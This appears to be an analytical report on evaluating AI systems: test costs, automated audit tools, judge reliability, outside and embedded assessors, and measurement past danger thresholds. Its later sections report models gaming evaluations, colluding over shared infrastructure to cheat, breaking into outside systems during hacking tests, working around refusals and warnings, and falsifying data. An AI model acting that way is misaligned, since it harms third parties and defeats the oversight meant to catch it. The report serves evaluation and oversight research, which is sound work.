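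Results from the field can also improve later laboratory tests. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* describes how an FDA database of medical device incidents revealed failures linked to patients' race, which led to new guidance on whom manufacturers should include in testing before release. OpenAI similarly turned its long-running model's misbehavior into tests. Money spent on surveillance can therefore improve later propensity evaluations, even when the model that caused the incident is no longer in use.

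## What does each kind of measurement cost, and how far can it be automated?

The EPA could rank thousands of chemicals only after it found cheap ways to estimate hazard and exposure. AI evaluation is also getting cheaper, but unevenly. AI agents can now run a broad test of a model's behavioral tendencies in a few hours. Tests of agents' capabilities often cost thousands of dollars and may need human experts for comparison. Studies of AI's effects on people still take months or years.

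### Prices, people and waiting time

The best price data concern capability tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs of AI agents, across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. Costs vary widely, however. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), testing one agent on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, costs from $7.80 to $2,829. Spending more doesn't reliably improve the result. On a set of 300 web tasks, one combination of model and scaffolding cost $1,577 and succeeded 40 percent of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42 percent.

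These prices cover a single pass. Hugging Face estimates that eight passes, which it considers statistically credible, would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000. Repetition can also change the results considerably. On one customer-service benchmark, performance can drop from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs.

Human comparisons can cost far more than running the AI. One pass through METR's RE-Bench costs $140 to $840 in computing, while its human baseline consists of 71 attempts by experts, each lasting up to eight hours. The Decoder reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for human research work in a later study. At that rate, the RE-Bench experts' time would cost up to $85,000. One baseline can be used for many models, but only while the tasks are still hard enough to be worth running. Baselines also require skilled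 people. Those who attempt tasks for METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* have about five years of relevant experience on average.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says uplift trials are held back by a shortage of talent, especially people who can run the operations, so money is apparently not the main obstacle. It also says that long, rigorous studies don't fit commercial release schedules, and proposes a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months.

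| Example | Money and computing | People | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmarks (capability) | About $40,000 for 21,730 runs | Experts to write tasks | Ordinary paid access to models | Hours |
| RE-Bench human baseline (capability) | Up to about $85,000 at $150 an hour | 71 expert attempts | None to the model | Up to 8 hours per attempt |
| Biology uplift trial (capability) | Not the main barrier, according to GovAI | 153 novices, up to 156 hours each | A laboratory, and models without their biology filters | 8 weeks, plus analysis |
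| Full Petri audit (propensity) | No dollar figure from its developer | Researchers to write and revise scenarios | Ordinary paid access to models | A few hours |
| Tennessee tutoring trial (field impact) | No known total | Staff and students in 18 schools | Message records and test scores | Two school years |

### Ten questions instead of hundreds

Fixed sets of questions are the easiest tests to make cheaper. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, an August study from Britain's AI Security Institute, ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. The benchmarks cover harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness. The team applied the standard statistical model of exams and treated a safe answer as a correct one. In that model, the amount a question reveals about a model is

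information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of a safe answer and a is how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. For a given a, a question that the model has an even chance of passing is about five times as informative as one it passes 95 percent of the time. An adaptive test therefore picks the most informative question for its current estimate of the model, records the answer, updates the estimate and picks again.

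About ten questions chosen this way were enough to estimate a model's full score on each of three benchmarks, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which cuts the cost by 97 to 99 percent. The error was 18 to 34 percent lower than with ten random questions. However, most of the saving comes from the benchmarks being much longer than they needed to be for scoring models, and only a small part comes from choosing questions adaptively. On the combined score for all eight benchmarks, 25 adaptive questions did about as well as 55 random ones, and 55 questions are still only about 1 percent of the total. By 50 questions, random choice matched or beat adaptive choice on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive choice also has a large initial cost, since the team had to collect up to a million answers to calibrate the questions.

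Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent of the differences between models across the eight benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard. A developer could therefore raise a model's average on a suite with several refusal tests by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

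The factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as the judge, and both in the contextual-harm group are scored by searching for particular strings of text. The truthfulness group contains TruthfulQA and, oddly, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither uses a large language model as its judge. With only eight benchmarks, it is hard to tell a shared tendency from a shared scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the factors' names summarize statistical patterns and aren't necessarily validated concepts.

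A shorter test keeps the faults of the original. An agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in the original version of one agent benchmark, and running that benchmark at a hundredth of the price would not have made it a better test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that the benchmarks predict safety in deployment, or that the same questions will stay informative for future models. Ten questions are also far too few to rule out rare failures.

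The same statistics can detect some models that change their behavior during a test. The researchers instructed models to be as cautious as possible when evaluated, sometimes only on certain questions. One check looked for improbable patterns of answers, and another compared the model's results with its earlier ones. Together, the two checks flagged 94 to 97 percent of these runs. A model trained to evade the checks might be flagged much less often.

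Hugging Face reports that researchers can so far shrink fixed-question benchmarks 100 to 200 times without losing the ranking of models, but agent benchmarks only 2 to 3.5 times, because each agent task is a long sequence of actions that costs money to run.

### Agents that write, run and grade the tests

Automation has gone furthest with tests of tendencies. Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the AI Security Institute relies on it heavily when testing whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, with the third version, Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, so that people would see the results as neutral. An audit has three steps:

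1. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, or picks from more than 170 that come with the tool.
2. An "auditor" model invents a user and a setting, simulates any tools, and talks with the model under test for up to 30 turns. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back and try another.
3. A "judge" model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 kinds of behavior, with a written reason for each score.

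The full set takes "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend", according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

Petri searches broadly for bad behavior, while its companion tool, Bloom, measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. A researcher describes the behavior, and AI agents write the scenarios, play them out and grade them. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) took a few days to build tests for four behaviors, including self-preservation and encouraging users' delusions. They then ran three sets of 100 scenarios per behavior on each of 16 models, a total of 19,200 conversations.

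People still have to improve the scenarios. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers revised Petri's instructions by hand because vague ones led the auditor to invent implausible details. Together with an automatic realism filter, the revisions cut stated evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47 percent. But opportunities for misbehavior were also harder to notice in the more natural scenarios, and some models probably scored lower because they missed them.

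### How far to trust the judges

Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed well with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But with only 40 transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.74 and 0.93, and the team had refined its instructions by studying this judge's mistakes. They also tested Bloom on ten models with planted quirks, and it distinguished nine of them from the normal model. In the tenth case, the normal model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to do so.

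The more recent *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports a similar result from an even smaller sample. A person graded 30 audits, ten for each of three automated judges, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Two of the judges agreed with the person in every case that could be decided. The paper attributes the third judge's disagreement to the person overlooking part of the rubric.

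High agreement can mean very little when the behavior is rare. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined a detector of whether agents had verified their work. The human reviewer found no verification in 75 of 81 cases, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed 93 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

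The detector that always answers "no" gets a kappa of 0. The real one got 0.29, where 1 would be perfect.

Even with a perfect judge, a test is unreliable if its result depends on arbitrary details of its setup. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material. Access to a real codebase lowered the average score for reward hacking from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target. In another pairing, transcripts of the target's past benchmark runs raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1, and the abstract of the benchmark's paper alone produced most of that increase. A developer could therefore report a mild or a serious problem with the same model by changing a few lines of the auditor's instructions.

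Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises users to compare scores between runs that use the same rubric rather than rely on absolute numbers. This helps if a change of setup affects all models alike, but the effect may differ between models. In Slater and colleagues' sycophancy tests, the codebase raised one target's scores and lowered another's with the same auditor, though each condition had only 20 audits.

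Automated judges are also least dependable on some of the most dangerous subjects, because their safety training leads them to refuse to rate some transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly ones about cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 9, so a second judge can rate most of the transcripts that the first one refuses.

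### What stays scarce

Once AI agents produce the transcripts, the main limit is the time people need to check them. If a person needs half an hour to read a conversation properly, checking 5 percent of Bloom's 19,200 conversations would take 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, whereas creating the tests took a few days.

AI can do some of the checking. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, a 2026 paper on automated audits of benchmarks, reports that all five AI models noticed that the official solution to a biology task had silently left out two samples, while the human experts missed it. In another case, an expert added a formatting rule that the task didn't need. People and models miss different things, which is a reason to use both.

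Testing whether an audit would find a hidden flaw requires models whose flaws are already known. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such "model organisms", with planted behaviors that they don't disclose when asked. Researchers have to keep building new ones as models and their likely flaws change.

Access to deployment materials also matters more. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments. The audits' "realism win rate", which measures how hard they are to distinguish from real use, rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. Outsiders can get public code, but they often can't get a company's internal tools and instructions.

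Field measurement gains the least from automation. AI can sort millions of conversations by topic, but a study that follows students for a school year still takes a school year, and the district still has to agree to share its test scores.

### Share of spending and share of results

When one kind of test becomes cheap, its share of the budget and its share of the results can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a developer has $1 million a year for behavior tests and trials with people, that a trial costs $100,000, and that automation cuts the price of a behavior test from $20,000 to $500:

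| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior tests | 20 for $400,000 | 400 for $200,000 |
| Trials with people | 6 for $600,000 | 8 for $800,000 |
| Behavior tests' share of spending | 40% | 20% |
| Behavior tests' share of results | 77% | 98% |

The developer now runs more trials than before, but anyone who only counted results would conclude that it had almost given up on them. Spending on the cheap tests falls only if their number grows by a smaller factor than their price drops. Here the price fell by a factor of 40 and the number rose by a factor of 20, so spending halved. If the developer had run 1,000 tests instead, it would have spent $500,000 on them and had less left for trials than before.

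Cheap tests could therefore crowd out more informative ones. They are always ready before a release, they fill a report with numbers, and executives may feel that 400 tests cover the subject. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Cheap tests are more likely to take attention and expert time from other work than money, because the people who read audit transcripts might otherwise be designing a realistic agent test or following up an odd result. Money is probably not the main problem for uplift trials, at least, since GovAI considers staff the tighter limit and an automated audit doesn't occupy anyone who could supervise a laboratory.

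Cheap tests can also make expensive ones more useful by showing where to look, much as the EPA's rough exposure estimates did. Petri can find a behavior, Bloom can estimate how common it is, and people can then study the cases that matter. This works only if the developer reserves money and staff for the later steps before the audits use them up.

Further audits also quickly lose value when they repeat the same situations. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran 1,500 Petri audits for each version of a model, but they covered only 15 kinds of failure, and scores within each kind tended to be similar. If a tenth of the variation in scores lay between kinds (a figure invented for illustration), the 1,500 audits would give about as much information as 138 independent ones. Another 1,500 on the same 15 kinds would raise that to only 144, so the money would be better spent on testing new kinds of failure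 or having people check the existing transcripts.

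## Should outside researchers leave capability testing to the companies?

With tools such as Petri, a small group outside the AI companies can run a broad test of a model's tendencies in an afternoon. Some safety researchers think outside groups should do much more of this work, and they argue from four premises:

1. Capability tests speed up capability research. Developers improve what they can measure, and elicitation produces scaffolding that makes models more capable.
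2. Companies will build capability tests anyway. They have less reason to test behavior, especially behavior that earns them money at users' expense.
3. Publishing behavior scores changes behavior. Capabilities will rise whatever outsiders do, but sycophancy could rise or fall, and no developer wants the worst score in a public ranking.
4. Small tendencies add up to a character. If training rewards many minor acts of manipulation, it may eventually produce a very manipulative model, so it pays to correct the minor ones early.

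Supporters of this view still value capability tests for forecasting when risks will arrive. Their argument is about where the next outside researcher or dollar should go.

### Acceleration and duplication

Measurement has driven progress in AI. The Transluce essay *toward a public science of model behavior* gives the example of ImageNet, a 2009 benchmark that let researchers compare image classifiers fairly. Elicitation can contribute to progress too. The scaffolding that made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting software flaws would work as well for an attacker as for an evaluator.

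On the other side, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* defends publishing tasks, results and even small improvements in agent design, arguing that this makes society significantly better at handling AI risks. Nobody has measured the size of this benefit or of the acceleration. Evaluators can reduce the acceleration by keeping their tasks and scaffolding private and publishing only the scores.

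The claim that outsiders' tests speed up AI also fits poorly with the claim that companies would build the same tests anyway. If a company would have built an equivalent test a month later, the outsider's version brings both progress and warning forward by at most a month. Duplication is therefore a good reason to spend the money elsewhere, but it also means the outsider did little harm.

How much outside researchers duplicate companies' work depends on the test. Companies need no help measuring how well their models write code, but outside funding has evidently filled part of a gap in testing for dangerous capabilities. In November 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, and testers have since used several of the resulting benchmarks on frontier models before release.

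Companies also neglect behavioral tendencies less than the argument assumes. Anthropic's September 2026 system card has nearly as many pages on them as on capabilities. The assumption is most plausible where a company's interests conflict with its users', for example if a chatbot keeps lonely people talking when they would be better off calling a friend.

### Public scores and training to the test

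A public ranking needs the same test for every developer. The Transluce essay notes that many behavior evaluations cover only a single date or one company's models, so readers can't build a ranking from them. If somebody did build one, developers could then train on situations like those in the test.

Suppose a model flatters users in 20 percent of the situations in a public test, and the next version does so in 2 percent. On a private set of similar situations, the rate falls only from 20 to 15 percent, so just 5 of the 18 points of improvement carried over. Open Philanthropy wants builders of capability benchmarks to hold back private questions and report the gap between public and private scores, and builders of behavior tests could do the same. But a private set in the same style would not help if the model had learned to recognize the style. *When can we trust model evaluations?* points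 out that simply running a model on a set of test cases is trustworthy only if the model isn't gaming the evaluation.

Training a model to the test is more dangerous in behavior evaluations than in capability evaluations. Training on a hacking benchmark makes a model look more capable than it is, which at worst causes needless alarm, while training on a behavior benchmark makes it look safer than it is. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* warns that the field could lock in a standard that makes deception very hard to evaluate, such as outside behavioral testing without access to a model's internals. Companies that met the standard might see little reason to look further.

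Secrecy also makes evaluations harder to check. The Transluce essay argues that behavior data should be open so that readers can notice what the original evaluators missed and challenge misleading tests. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring rubric and old scenarios while keeping the current scenarios private.

Published scores also influence where safety researchers and funders put their effort. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, harrymayne1 writes that a test that can't distinguish malicious scheming from obedience to instructions may draw resources away from more serious threats. That is a reason to improve behavior tests before making many more of them.

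The premise about character is the least certain, though it has some support. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favored a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Training can evidently strengthen a general habit. But it doesn't follow that reducing sycophancy would also reduce power-seeking, and a model with a hidden aim might behave very well in everyday use. Even if the premise is false, sycophancy is worth measuring because it harms users now.

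### The case for more capability research

Open Philanthropy made nearly the opposite case in a later request for proposals, which was due to close in April 2025. It was concerned with "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to act, such as by pausing training, if a model reaches a certain capability. These promises appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will progress, because they require nothing until the capability appears. They work only if somebody can tell when it has appeared, and Open Philanthropy worried that capability evaluation was not mature enough to detect this. It offered grants of roughly $200,000 to $5 million to address three problems.

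One problem was that the tests were too easy or too far removed from the danger. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, measures a precursor to catastrophic cyber capability but doesn't directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown software flaws. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that take world-class experts days, so that success would be compelling evidence of danger. It was right to worry that models would reach the top of the scale on existing tests. The best score on FrontierMath had already risen from under 2 percent to 25 percent, and even its hardest tier is now nearly solved.

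Another problem was that the science was immature. Evaluators could describe what a model did today but struggled to predict what better scaffolding or further training would add. Open Philanthropy asked whether cheap tests could show when to run expensive ones, and whether further training reliably reveals sandbagging. *Declare and Justify* concludes that many of the assumptions behind current evaluations cannot yet be well justified. The remaining problem was that outsiders had limited access to models, which tighter security would restrict further.

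These two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The argument for behavior tests is strongest against building another public coding benchmark, which companies would build anyway and use to improve their products. Open Philanthropy argues for work with much less commercial appeal, such as finding out what can be concluded from a failed test. Outside researchers can leave the coding benchmark to the companies and still have good reason to do the work Open Philanthropy recommends.

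### Checking the companies' claims

Outsiders have to take a company's test results on trust, even when the test is excellent. A developer may want to look capable to customers and harmless to regulators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues add in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that safety teams can face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date, and that close-knit teams may talk themselves out of their doubts. The paper also reports that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

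OpenAI uses outside capability tests to supplement its own. For GPT-5, it arranged external assessments of areas including long-running autonomy, laboratory planning and hacking, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. If outside groups gave up capability testing, nobody independent would have the skills to check a company's claim that its model can't help build a new kind of weapon. Auditors can rerun a sample of the company's tests instead of creating a rival to each one, and try harder to elicit dangerous capabilities where a false result would matter most.

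### What outsiders are able to measure

Outside researchers' choices depend at least as much on their access to models as on their priorities. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users as of December 2025. People who investigate models without an invitation also lack legal protection. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) reports that, as a result, many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. The paper proposes standard flaw reports, legal terms that protect good-faith research, and a center to pass reports to everyone affected.

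Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of auditing, with rough cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Length | Access | Cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice |
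| 2 | Months | Samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years | All models, their weights and their training data | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections as well | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

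In January 2026 only the first level was in use, and Brundage and colleagues recommended the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An outsider can test hacking ability at the first level, but investigating sandbagging properly requires access to model internals, which the second level provides. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left structural effects, such as the gradual loss of human skills, out of their proposal.

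### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access. Apollo Research had a strong argument for something of the kind. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it pointed out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. On November 16 OpenAI named four organizations that would work inside the company:

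| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
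| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, using models' internal activity | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

All four projects concern tendencies and safeguards, and none is mainly about dangerous capabilities or effects on users. This new access therefore pushes outside work in the direction that supporters of behavior tests recommend.

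The publication terms leave the assessors some independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI turned down. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. That restriction matters because the long-running model described earlier misbehaved during internal use. Assessors must also expect delays, since OpenAI's principles for outside assessment include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors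 should test*).

Researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also considers the promise unmet. The pilots are also shorter than GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends. GovAI wants continuous assessment that includes the security controls and permissions for AI agents inside the company, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

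Conflicts of interest are harder to settle by contract. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing and approves the staff. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a general policy of charging a fair market rate that never depends on the outcome and excluding staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks much like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

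Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and that it can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. The last objection applies to these pilots because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the terms, so Transluce has something to lose from a harsh report. Publishing refused requests makes such pressure easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

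### One group's choice and the field's

A group deciding what to work on should consider what others already do. Suppose three outside groups can each check a company's claim that its model cannot help make a new biological weapon. If the claim is false, each group has a 60 percent chance of discovering this, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them discovers it is about 94 percent (1 − 0.4³).

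If one group switches to measuring sycophancy, the chance falls to 84 percent. That may be worthwhile if nobody else is measuring sycophancy well, and the group might then do best to put no effort into capabilities. But if all three groups switch at once for the same reason, the chance falls to zero. The best split overall might be two groups on weapons and one on sycophancy, with no group dividing its own time.

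Which group should switch depends on each group's expertise and access to models. A group with virologists and access to unreleased models would be hard to replace in weapons testing, while a group with neither could test for sycophancy through a public interface. The groups can tell each other their plans so that they don't all switch at once, or a funder that supports all three can pay two of them to continue their current work.

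## What should be measured once a model has crossed a danger threshold?

Once a model can help make a weapon, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability, and outside groups no longer have that claim to check. The case for safety then has to rest on whatever else prevents the ability from causing harm. For misuse, the developer has to show that its safeguards keep the ability away from people who would abuse it. For misalignment, it has to show that the model doesn't tend to use the ability unasked, and that somebody would notice and stop it if it did.

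Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this change for sabotage by AI systems. While the risk is merely plausible, a developer's case may "rely heavily on capability limitations." As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to draw on restricted access, monitoring, and evidence both that the model cannot sabotage work unnoticed and that it lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

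Once a model has crossed a danger threshold, another test of the same ability is worth much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year seriously try to use a model for cyberattacks, that 2 percent of them get past the safeguards, and that the model succeeds for 90 percent of those who do. That gives an expected 18 successful attacks a year. If a better capability test shows that the true success rate is 95 percent, the estimate rises to 19. But if nobody has measured the safeguards well, and anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent of attackers might get through, there could be anywhere from about 1 to 90 successful attacks, so the next dollar should go to testing the safeguards.

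By September 2026, for example, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest level in its framework. Astra's later success on the Zero Energy test network was useful information for people who defend networks, but it could not raise the rating any further.

### Biological weapons in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called ASL-3, meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the ability. Uplift trials contributed to the decision to use ASL-3.

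An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a follow-up capability assessment alongside such an upgrade, to confirm that the model did not need stronger safeguards still. Anthropic decided that Opus 4 did not need them. Capability tests were therefore still useful to the company after the crossing, but for checking the next threshold up. OpenAI also acted before it had proof. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls.

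It is sensible for a company to act when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, because a false alarm costs money and frustrates legitimate biologists, while false reassurance could contribute to an epidemic. But this also means a company can "cross" a threshold because its tests have become too easy, without any jump in what the model can do.

After a model crossed a danger threshold, the main question was whether its protections worked. These protections include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. In an early 2026 risk report, Anthropic examined the availability of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests, and how it had dealt with them.

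In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a serious failure that didn't involve jailbreaks: its biological filters had not covered some contractors' traffic for eleven months. The gap affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed it earlier, and its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons got worse in retrospect, according to rud.is (2026), a commentary on the risk report. The gap shows that testing a filter's accuracy is not enough, though it isn't evidence that any contractor sought help with a weapon. If a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests in the traffic it screens, but screens only 95 percent of traffic, about 6 percent of dangerous requests get through. Tests of the filter's accuracy would miss about five-sixths of those, because they never reached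 the filter.

### Hacking in 2026

OpenAI's crossing of its cybersecurity threshold is much better documented. A model can reach the Critical level either by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI reached this conclusion after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

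A positive finding took another 25 days. Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws while being tested on the version of ExploitBench that OpenAI had rebuilt from recent flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These results show that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. Extending that conclusion from a few such systems to "many" is still a judgment, though a reasonable one.

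A convincing negative result from those 25 days of capability testing would have let OpenAI lift some expensive controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. Staff aim to get an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity coming to light. For the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28.

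The measurements OpenAI published with Astra were largely about tendencies and safeguards. The table compares it with its predecessor, using figures from OpenAI and the OpenAI system card:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
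| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Refused jailbreak requests for cyber help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Serious misbehavior flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

Astra's zero in the first row is informative about its propensity partly because earlier tests had clearly established its capability. Attacking the off-limits systems was about as hard as some of the easier problems in the same benchmark, so Astra very probably could have done it.

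Other tests were less reassuring. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software outside the exercise. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, such attacks occurred in 2 of 500 runs. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo therefore declined to treat the low rates as substantial evidence of alignment.

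A refusal rate of 91.5 percent is also too low to rely on alone. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten different jailbreaks would have about a 59 percent chance of getting at least one past the model. OpenAI adds filters outside the model for this reason, and misuse risk depends on how often an attack gets past all the layers together.

### What the frameworks require past each threshold

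| Threshold | What the company requires or plans | What it has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as those of 2025 | Jailbreaks, filter coverage, attackers' methods |
| Anthropic: help with novel chemical or biological weapons | The same protections for more kinds of use, and warnings to policymakers about likely routes | The same, across more uses |
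| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Regular reports on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk | Tendencies, and how well monitoring works |
| Anthropic: automated research | Logging and analysis of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, outside review | Tendencies, and whether audits find known flaws |
| OpenAI: High | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment | Safeguards, and the model's own behavior |
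| OpenAI: Critical | The same, and safeguards during development | The same, before and during internal use |

Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. In September 2025 it extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that reach the critical levels for AI research.

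These requirements leave a lot to the companies' judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says it is very unclear how much assurance the misuse safeguards must provide. Anthropic's policy has become less binding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from more ambitious industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to follow alone.

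Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so a model with Astra's abilities would not cross any of the policy's thresholds through hacking alone. The company still tests for hacking and deploys cyber safeguards. According to rud.is, cyber is the biggest driver of change in the August risk report.

### A capability test that revealed tendencies

OpenAI's models were taking a test of hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, there had been warning signs weeks earlier, when models in training were given tasks that were accidentally impossible and used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaw and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel.

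Other developers then searched their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems, and later found a fourth, from January. In each case the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online. Meta has also disclosed a break-in during testing.

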